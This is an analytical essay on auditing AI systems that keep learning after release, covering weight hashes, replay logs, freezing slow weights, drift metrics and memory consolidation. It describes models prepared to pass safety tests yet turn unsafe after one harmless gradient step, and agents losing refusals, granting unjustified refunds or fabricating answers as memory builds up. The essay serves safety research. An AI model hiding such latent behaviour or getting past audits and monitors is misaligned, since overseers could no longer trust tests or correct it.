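SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string called a hash. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The auditor records the hash of the audited weights, and an inspector can later check whether the deployed file has the same one. The hash has to cover everything that is supposed to be frozen, along with the program that runs the model. This comparison checks only the file on disk, so the auditor needs separate evidence of what the server is executing.

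A reset restores the tested system and also helps an auditor find the cause of a failure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) warns that harm from a learning system could come from its original training, its later learning or both. With a frozen level, the auditor can ask the current system and a reset copy the same question several times. If only the current system gives the dangerous answer, the fast state is at least part of the cause. If that state is a list of 1,000 notes and a single note causes the answer, the auditor can find it in about ten rounds by deleting half of the remaining candidates and retesting each time.

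If the operator logs every input in order, along with the random seeds used in sampling, an auditor can start from the reset system and recompute the current fast state. A match shows that the log accounts for the state and that nobody edited the state by hand. Logging takes much less storage than saving every state. In the 760-million-parameter model of Tandon and colleagues, 88 million parameters change after every 1K tokens. At two bytes each, those parameters take up 176 megabytes, while the tokens take up about 4 kilobytes. But a full replay repeats all the original computation, so an operator might save the state occasionally and let auditors recompute a random sample of the stretches in between. If 100 of 1,000 stretches contain an unlogged change, recomputing ten chosen at random finds at least one about 65 per cent of the time. The log would also contain everything users wrote, which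 creates a privacy problem.

Replay works only if the computation is deterministic, and on the processors that run language models it often isn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 or 0.6, depending on which pair the computer adds first. A busy server may group its additions differently from a quiet one. The update rule determines whether such differences matter. The scalar memory from an earlier section multiplies any discrepancy by 0.9 at each step, so the discrepancy fades. If a rule multiplied it by 1.1, a discrepancy of one ten-millionth would grow to a tenth in 145 steps, and the replay would end in a different state.

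Freezing the slow level also lets auditors compare every later state with the same starting system. They can do this for one deployment in March and June, or for two deployments on the same day. If developers had retrained the slow weights between measurements, a difference could come from either the retraining or the fast state.

A system can pass all these checks and still behave badly. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer malicious requests once it used its accumulated memory, even though its weights never changed.

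### One gradient step on harmless data

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testing a model's answers before release, however thoroughly, cannot establish how it will behave after it learns something new. They start from a list of forbidden question-and-answer pairs and call a model aligned if it produces none of them. The model is robustly aligned, for a given set of training data, if it still produces none after one gradient step of any size on those data. Under mild conditions, an aligned model need not be robustly aligned, and no test of its answers can certify that it is, even with unlimited questions. This holds even if the training data are harmless and unrelated to the forbidden answers. This is because many different settings of the weights give identical answers, but the effect of a gradient step depends on the weights themselves.

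To show that this can happen in language models, Bakman and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well before an update and badly after it. The update was one gradient step on 32 harmless general-instruction examples. The table gives percentages for the prepared Llama model, including tests with update data not used in the preparation.

| Data for the single update | Harmful requests answered safely | Trivia questions answered correctly | Recovery of facts the model should withhold |
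|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 95.4 | 54.9 | 0 |
| The 32 examples used in preparation | 8.5 | 6.2 | 100 |
| Other examples from the same collection | 9.4 | 8.1 | 100 |
| A different instruction collection | 22.3 | 52.6 | 100 |
| Maths problems | 92.3 | 54.9 | 0 |

The original Llama model hardly changed after any of these updates. The prepared model's failure continued past the first step, and after 200 steps on the harmless examples used in preparation, the model still answered only 18.5 per cent of harmful requests safely.

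Maths problems did little damage here, but that depended on the step size. Bakman and colleagues also prepared a Llama model for a step ten times larger, and an update on maths problems then raised its average score from 1.03 to 4.85, on a scale from 1 for a safe answer to 5 for a harmful one. With a step ten times smaller than in the table, the preparation failed. The model answered nearly half of the harmful requests unsafely before the update and about as many afterwards.

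The theory also predicts that the number of forbidden answers a single step can release may grow in proportion to the number of hidden units. Bakman and colleagues tested this by training adapters on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to produce random strings of tokens only after an update. As the adapter rank rose from 2 to 16, the number of strings the model could hide grew roughly in proportion. They describe this as growth with model scale, but they varied only the number of trainable parameters in one model, so the experiment doesn't show that a larger language model can hide more.

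Bakman and colleagues also do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. Their prepared models do not behave exactly like the originals, so a broader test might tell them apart, although a developer could add the questions from any known test to the preparation. An auditor without independent evidence of how a model was trained therefore cannot certify its future behaviour from its present answers.

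### When only the fast state moves

Even with the slow weights frozen, this result applies if some of the faster levels learn by gradient steps. In the proof, only the last two layers change and the rest of the network stays frozen, much as in the design of Tandon and colleagues, where the updating layers are near the output. A hidden failure could be stored in the learned starting values of those layers. The freeze would then preserve it, and a matching hash would show only that those values had not changed.

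The theorem does not directly cover a system whose fast state is text, because reading a note involves no gradient step. For such a system, a later state is a longer input, so an auditor could in principle reach it through ordinary testing. But there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten tokens.

Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or behaviour after updates. A freeze helps with all three because the auditor then knows which layers will change, by what rule and from what starting point. With ordinary fine-tuning, the auditor would have to guess what a future developer will do. Inspecting the weights directly is still difficult, since nobody can simply read what a memory's keys and values mean. For now, it is more practical to let the system learn and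 then test it.

### How long an evaluation stays valid

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that once a model's weights learn in use, an evaluation of it gradually goes out of date. In its example, an imaginary coding assistant gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. It also learns to refuse less, because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason. The original tests of its abilities and refusals no longer describe it, even though nobody has attacked it. An article in Lawfare raises a similar concern about regulation. An audit before release can measure how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, but later use in a pharmaceutical company might make the model more capable of helping.

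The Oxford essay excludes memory systems with fixed weights from its argument because an operator can delete a harmful document from memory, while nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. This is a good reason to think these memory systems are easier to repair, but their evaluations can still become invalid, as the coding agent's lost refusals show.

The essay suggests, as one remedy, compartmentalisation, which would separate stable components that carry safety behaviour from components that learn. This is close to the freeze proposal. The essay also suggests limits on drift, logs of updates and continuous certification, and describes none of these as fully developed.

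Its most ambitious idea is to monitor mechanisms as well as behaviour. If researchers knew which 50 internal features implement refusal, they could check those features after every batch of updates. But features in a frozen level might pass this check even after the model has stopped refusing. This happened in Lee and colleagues' experiments, where harmful training removed refusals by changing the unfrozen layers. A monitor would need to check whether the rest of the network still acts on the frozen features.

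### Evaluating histories instead of snapshots

In the 2026 position paper *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues count context and stored memory as learning too. They describe a system by what it can do and what it tends to do, and argue that evaluators should study how both change with experience. Evaluators would try to find out what kinds of behaviour a system could develop, then forecast how each deployed copy will change.

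To explore the possibilities, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of sessions in a sandbox. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would test the system with learning suspended because, as the Oxford essay points out, a system that learns from its evaluations may learn to pass them without becoming safer. If the fast state is separate from the slow weights, evaluators can test a copy and then discard it. They can also continue from one saved state in several different ways.

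The sandbox records would then serve as training data for a monitor, which would predict a system's later behaviour from its current state and next inputs and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example by Bigelow and others, who used a Bayesian model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context.

The paper reports no experiments of its own, and it acknowledges two fundamental obstacles. A learning system may be chaotic, so that tiny differences in its state or inputs grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. It may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Every run in the sandbox might settle into a harmless pattern even though a rare series of inputs would lead to a harmful one. One pair of diverging runs is enough to demonstrate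 chaos, and one run that settles into a new pattern reveals another attractor, but no number of well-behaved runs can rule out either.

Freezing the slow weights removes neither obstacle, since both can occur under a fixed update rule. It does ensure that the sandbox and the deployed system follow the same rule, so retraining of the slow weights can't make the sandbox evidence outdated.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems that are easier to predict. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings different states closer together when they receive the same inputs. The scalar memory has such a rule. After 44 steps, less than 1 per cent of any initial difference remains, so tests on short histories are informative about long ones. But the rule also makes the memory lose information about older inputs. Feedback can bring back multiple attractors, as it did when users echoed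 the scalar system's answers.

They also propose limiting how much experience a system accumulates before forecasts become unreliable, and adding circuit-breakers that pause or roll back learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system's behavior. With a frozen level, the operator can roll back learning by restoring an earlier fast state.

### Bounded and legible updates

How much a frozen level reveals about the whole system depends on which updates the faster levels can make. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates unbounded if they can take a system arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. It calls them legible if people can read what the system has learned, as they can with text notes, and inscrutable if they cannot, as with most changes to weights. Both distinctions are matters of degree. A later post in the same sequence, *angles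 of attack for continual learning safety*, predicts that some memories will be more efficient to store as text and others as weights.

| | Legible updates | Inscrutable updates |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded** | Auditors can test the permitted range, read what the system has stored and remove harmful entries | Auditors can test the permitted range, but may have to reset everything to remove one harmful change |
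| **Unbounded** | Auditors can read and remove entries, but tests from before release may say little about the current system | Auditors can confirm that the slow weights are unchanged and that a reset works, but learn little about current behaviour |

A frozen level is most informative when updates are bounded and auditors can read them. Tests of the original system then carry over to later states to some extent, and auditors can see what has been added. But the bound has to apply to behaviour. Allowing only a single small gradient step strictly limits how much a system's weights change, yet one step was enough to make the prepared Llama model unsafe.

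Legibility also has limits, because an auditor can read a note about a refund that earned a high rating without realising that the agent will start granting refunds to everyone. Tests with synthetic memories may miss this kind of effect. The post cites Alex Mallen's argument that evaluators can make a synthetic memory as large as a real one, but will find it much harder to imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of use. The post also suggests updating the fast state only after a monitor has approved the output, though a harmless-looking refund might still pass.

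### The Goal Drift Index

To enforce a bound on behaviour, developers need a way to measure how far a system has moved. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index that compares a model's current response with its first response to the same task:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

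The meaning term is the distance between numerical representations of the two responses. The distribution term compares recent responses as a group with the baseline, and the other terms compare layout and word frequencies. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights using a small set of examples that people had labelled for drift. The process stops if the index exceeds 0.44.

Qwen3-8B repeatedly revised its answers to 189 problems, for up to 20 cycles each. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 on coding and from 0.689 to 0.805 on maths, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 on questions that test truthfulness. The average index was between 0.320 and 0.354 in all three areas, well below the threshold. Separate checks of explicit rules found no violations in coding or maths but 170 in the truthfulness tasks, including 91 fabrications. A low average index therefore did not mean the model was behaving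 as intended.

The experiment is also weak evidence that the index can control drift. Sahoo and colleagues describe the cycles as self-improvement, but each cycle gives the model a new prompt and apparently leaves its weights unchanged. They ran the model only with the safeguards, so we don't know how much it would have drifted without them. The paper is also inconsistent, giving the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5 and 91.5 per cent and the number of calibration tasks as both 6 and 18.

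A more basic problem is that the index measures changes in text, which can be large when the objective is the same and small when it is different. The meaning term equals 0.5 when two responses have unrelated representations, which adds only 0.19 to the index. If the responses also share no vocabulary, the total rises to 0.31. With an unchanged layout, the index would stay below the threshold unless the distribution term reached about 0.45, so a response could be unrelated to the original in both meaning and wording without stopping the process. A correct answer in a new format could add up to 0.21 for its layout alone. The index may also miss an objective that was wrong from the start, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge.

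With a frozen reference, auditors could measure something closer to the objective. They could give the reset system and a copy of the current one the same situations and compare how often each grants an unjustified refund or answers a harmful request. The comparison would cover only the situations they thought to include.

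## What freezing costs and why developers may unfreeze

Freezing the slowest level gives auditors a fixed point of comparison, but it also stops the part of the system with the most lasting memory from storing anything new. Most measurements of this drawback come from researchers who want systems to learn continually, and these researchers record accuracy, not whether an objective stayed the same.

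### What a fixed part costs in Hope

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues tested their Hope architecture by changing one component at a time. In three versions, they moved the projection for keys, values or queries from the faster levels to the slowest one, so that it stayed fixed while the model read. In another, they removed the continuum memory system. The table gives each version's perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

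| Version | Perplexity | Accuracy on reasoning tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Hope | 12.24 | 58.1 |
| Key projection in the slowest level | 13.77 | 56.9 |
| Value projection in the slowest level | 13.90 | 55.1 |
| Query projection in the slowest level | 12.19 | 57.4 |
| No continuum memory system | 13.04 | 57.3 |

The full model's scores equal the averages for Hope with 1.3 billion parameters, so these tests probably used that size. Fixing the value projection raised perplexity by 14 per cent and lowered accuracy by three points, though accuracy still beat the 53.4 per cent of a Transformer of the same size. Fixing the query projection barely worsened the results. That test also suggests that the tested model let its queries adapt, which the paper leaves unclear. The paper gives no spread between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. If the researchers trained each version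 with its fixed part in place, as is usual in such tests, freezing part of a finished system could reduce performance more.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues also isolated the feed-forward blocks by comparing an ordinary Transformer with a version that has the same attention but feed-forward blocks that keep updating. They gave both models 18 tests of finding facts in texts of 4K to 16K tokens. On the three simplest tests, which hide a pass key in the text, the updating version scored 100 per cent and the Transformer between 76 and 89. On the other 15, the two were never more than 3.3 points apart, and the updating version led by 0.3 points on average. Fixed feed-forward blocks therefore do little harm when attention can still reach the whole text.

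Fixed feed-forward blocks hurt performance more when a model had to learn tasks in sequence. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues had models learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their pre-training, from material in the context. A model with fixed blocks did well on each language separately, but when it learned them one after the other, its performance fell almost to its pre-trained level. With three additional levels of updating memory, the model nearly matched the fixed model's results on each language alone.

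On long medical records, research papers and a retrieval test, every version with updating blocks beat the fixed baseline, and more levels generally helped. How often the slowest block should update is less clear. The paper reports that performance falls as the lowest update frequency rises, because the most persistent memory becomes more adaptive and retains less. But it also recommends a setting of "2K" over "512" because it needs less compute and performs almost as well. The larger number needs less compute only if it counts the tokens between updates, as Behrouz did when he described the experiments. On that reading, performance falls as the slowest block updates less often, which contradicts the paper's explanation.

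The fixed baseline had no updating blocks, so its lower scores show how much freezing every block lowers performance. The freeze proposal would freeze one block and keep several updating, so neither reading shows how much performance it would lose.

Hope's most impressive result also depended on changing the slow weights. In BABILong, a benchmark that scatters the facts needed to answer a question through a very long text, GPT-4 and the other large models failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Hope still performed well at ten million tokens, a result that *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes as almost perfect. But the researchers had fine-tuned Hope for the benchmark and had not fine-tuned the large models. Without fine-tuning, the small models, including Hope, could perform much worse. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues explain that fine-tuning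 adjusts the slower levels so that they can adapt fast and manage the memory in the faster ones.

A developer could do such fine-tuning before release and freeze the result. This works for tasks the developer can foresee. If users later bring a task that needs a different way of managing memory, the faster levels must work with slow weights that were not fine-tuned for it.

### Moving the slow weights less

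A compromise is to let the faster levels learn most of the new material and change the slow weights only a little. *Learning, Fast and Slow* tests this with prompts as the fast state, mostly on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. In each cycle, a search procedure improves a set of prompts for the next batches of problems. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights for six steps while the model uses those prompts.

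The benefits of training the weights and improving the prompts varied by task. On a hard fact-checking test, the model answered 11.6 per cent of questions correctly with trained weights and the original prompt, and 10.6 per cent with the original weights and improved prompts. With both changes, it answered 21.2 per cent correctly. In mathematics, almost all of the gain from 20.0 to 47.2 per cent came from training the weights. The paper concludes that adapting context alone typically cannot match the gains from updating the weights.

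The figure for prompts alone may understate what a frozen model could do, because the search tuned those prompts for weights that were also changing. A frozen system with trainable adapters would also have more capacity than one that can only change its prompts. Still, freezing the weights and relying on prompts would have lost about half the final accuracy in fact-checking and nearly all the improvement in mathematics.

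Training both parts was also more efficient than training the weights alone. It reached the best accuracy of weight-only training in a third of the steps on fact-checking and on predicting the output of computer code, and in about 70 per cent of the steps on mathematics. The final weights stayed closer to the original model as well. The researchers measured this distance by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same text:

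$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right]$$

At equal accuracy, the divergence was up to 70 per cent lower than with weight-only training. This is probably because the prompts contained task-specific instructions, so less of that information had to be trained into the weights.

Staying close to the original model also preserved the ability to learn. When a model trained on mathematics through its weights alone was then trained on fact-checking, its accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A model that had learned mathematics through both prompts and weights learned fact-checking almost as well as the original model did. In continuous runs that switched from fact-checking to code after 200 steps, weight-only training raised accuracy on code by 2.6 points, while combined training raised it by 21.3.

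These results support keeping the slow level near its starting point rather than letting it move freely, but not freezing it completely, since the combined method outperformed prompts alone. They also do not show whether staying close to that point protects an objective, because the main experiments measured only accuracy on reasoning tasks.

Low divergence protects less than the 70 per cent figure suggests. For small changes, divergence grows with the square of the distance the model moves, so 70 per cent less divergence means only about 45 per cent less movement. Two such runs in the same direction would move the model slightly further than one ordinary run. To bound the update, developers would have to limit the model's total distance from the tested version, not just the distance it moves in each run.

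Divergence is also an average over the prompts used to measure it, and in these experiments those prompts came from the training tasks. Suppose a model's chance of refusing a harmful request falls from 99 to 1 per cent, but only one prompt in a thousand contains such a request and nothing else changes. The divergence on that prompt is about 4.5, but the average is 0.0045, and it would be zero if the test set contained no harmful requests.

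### Adding to a slow level without overwriting it

Consolidation changes the slower levels more directly. *Language Models Need Sleep* divides a system's operation into waking periods, when it takes in new data, and sleep periods, when it receives little or no new data and works on what it has already learned. During sleep, knowledge moves from a faster block to a slower one just before the faster block's next update would overwrite it.

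The transfer follows the scheme Behrouz outlined in the Cognitive Revolution interview, with the original model as teacher and an updated copy as student. The paper adds a small low-rank network, called an expert, attached to the slower block. Training changes only this expert. The system then updates the faster block, clears that block's temporary experts and starts using the new expert.

The slower block's old weights stay fixed during this procedure, which protects the knowledge in them from being overwritten. If one block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, the slower block receives ten new experts before its own weights change. If developers set the update frequency of those weights to zero, the block could still keep receiving experts. An auditor who hashed only the original weights would find a match, even though the block's outputs had changed.

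A new expert sits in the slowest level but otherwise acts as fast state, much like an adapter around a frozen base. Turner and colleagues caused broad misalignment with only a rank-one adapter. Developers who freeze the slowest level would therefore have to avoid adding experts to it and also freeze the router that chooses among them.

The system passes a faster block's knowledge on to a slower one, so it can reuse the faster block's space. In the interview, Behrouz explained that this keeps the model from growing indefinitely. But the slowest level has no slower level to pass its experts to, so in a long deployment it would eventually have to grow, overwrite something or stop accepting new knowledge.

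In a test with 200 passages of text, a four-level system that slept answered 46.2 per cent of questions about the passages without having them in its context, compared with 31.9 per cent for the original model. The difference overstates what a frozen system would lose, because it could keep the passages in a text memory and look up the answers. The gain in mathematics is harder to get from a text memory. Consolidation raised Qwen3-8B's score on one competition from 73.8 to 79.2 per cent, but on the next year's competition only from 68.1 to 69.0.

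The transfer step copies bad lessons as readily as good ones. It trains the expert to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, and it also rewards the student for continuing the teacher's text in a similar way:

$$r = \gamma\,r_{\text{meaning}} + (1-\gamma)\,r_{\text{wording}}$$

The first term is 1 if the two continuations mean the same and 0 otherwise, and the second is higher when fewer edits are needed to turn one into the other. Both terms measure how closely the student resembles the teacher, so if the faster block has learned to grant every refund, the student is rewarded for doing the same.

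A second stage of sleep, called dreaming, selects what the system learns. The model writes synthetic texts, and the procedure keeps those that would change the weights most, plus a few at random. It then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each text and assigns the text a reward if the copy does better on the task. Dreaming accounted for most of the gain in the test with passages, where the score without it was only 36.2 per cent. But the selection depends on performance, so it would reject a harmful lesson only if the lesson also hurt performance.

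Developers could also test each copy's values at this point. The procedure already makes a separate copy for each text, so it could check whether that copy still refuses harmful requests and discard the text if the copy does not. This would examine behaviour after learning, as Bakman and colleagues recommend. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues did not try it.

### Should values move into slower levels?

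Behrouz's own answer to value drift relies on consolidation, which would carry what a model learns from human feedback into its more persistent components. He regards reinforcement learning with people in the loop as only a starting point.

Developers have some reason to unfreeze the slowest level, because memory in the faster levels is fragile. A correction held there can fade unless someone repeats it, as in the scalar memory. A permanent freeze would leave every correction learned after release in these faster levels, or in notes that the system may later delete. If the slow weights contain the wrong objective, consolidating corrections into them gives developers a way to replace it.

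Bad lessons can also become persistent. Behrouz relies on the transfer step to filter them out. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, suggested that a model could check during sleep whether a new claim contradicts its core beliefs. He also noted that this check can go wrong, recalling that Claude had recently dismissed true reports of current events as implausible. A filter that gives too much weight to old beliefs would reject good corrections along with bad lessons.

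Over a long deployment, the filter would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose 1 per cent of lessons are bad and the filter independently catches 99 per cent of those. Each lesson then has a one in 10,000 chance of being bad and getting through. After 10,000 lessons, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one bad lesson has entered the slow level. Later good lessons might undo the damage, but a bad lesson that changes how the system responds to correction could prevent that.

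The earlier comparison between freezing and further training shows when the risk might still be worth taking. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the slow weights hold the right objective, and that consolidation would corrupt a right objective 1 per cent of the time and correct a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. Consolidation then causes a loss in 0.9 per cent of cases and a gain in 2 per cent, so it beats freezing. If the risk of corruption is 5 per cent instead, the loss rate rises to 4.5 per cent and freezing is better. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a language model.

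Consolidation also weakens the reset, because discarding the fast state no longer removes a lesson once it is in the slow weights. An operator could restore an older copy of the slow weights, but would lose every good lesson learned since. Private information is hard to remove for the same reason, and Behrouz himself calls continual learning a huge danger for privacy.

Behrouz and the advocates of a freeze may also have different values in mind. He speaks of a model that adapts to its user's values, whereas the freeze is meant to preserve an objective that developers chose and auditors examined. Moving a user's preferences into the slow level could serve that user well and still undo a safeguard that protects other people.

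Behrouz describes continual learning as both an opportunity and a threat for alignment, and admits that he has no concrete solution to value drift. The sleep experiments test only whether consolidation can transfer knowledge and skills.

### A freeze that lasts until the next release

Developers can keep the slow weights strictly frozen throughout a deployment and still let that deployment change the next model's slow weights. This happens if they save conversations, user ratings or agents' notes and include them in the next round of training. Text that users publish, such as the persona "seeds" and "spores" that Lopez found on Reddit, may also reach the training data through collections of web pages, even if the developer keeps no records.

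The slowest level then has a very low update frequency instead of a frequency of zero. As with any slow block, a rare update can still be large. No data on how much this route changes objectives is available, but a simple model shows how it could work. Let $\theta_n$ be the behaviour that training gives to release $n$, with $+1$ as the intended value. During deployment, the fast state lowers this behaviour by $\delta$. If a share $\rho$ of the next training data comes from deployment and the rest still represents the intended behaviour, then

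$$\theta_{n+1} = (1-\rho) + \rho\,(\theta_n - \delta)$$

With $\delta = 0.5$ and a fifth of the data from deployment, the value settles at 0.875 over successive releases. With four fifths from deployment, the next four releases have values of 0.60, 0.28, 0.02 and −0.18. The value becomes negative even though each release kept its weights frozen. The change from one release to the next also shrinks, from 0.40 to about 0.20, so an auditor who compared each model only with its predecessor might think the models were becoming more stable. Comparing each model with the first release would reveal the drift.

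Developers could avoid the loop by excluding deployment records from training, but those records show which tasks people bring and where the system fails. Labenz argued that a company that could return everything its model learned in use to a shared core might build the best model, win more customers and so collect more experience. A competitor that kept its slow weights frozen would not gain this advantage.

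He also described an alternative, in which each copy specialises in one job and gradually loses abilities it does not need. This could make some failures less likely, because a copy that has forgotten a subject can do less harm with it. But if the forgetting extends to the slow weights, the system may lose safeguards that it rarely uses. Behrouz preferred a variety of systems with different strengths to one that learns about everything.

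A developer who trains on deployment records can filter them for harmful behaviour, label which text came from a model, and limit the records' share of the training data. The new slow weights would still need a full audit, because their hash would no longer match the previous release's and small changes in behaviour may hide larger ones. OpenAI's first step in repairing ChatGPT's weakening safeguards was to update the model, which shows why developers are unlikely to give up new releases altogether.
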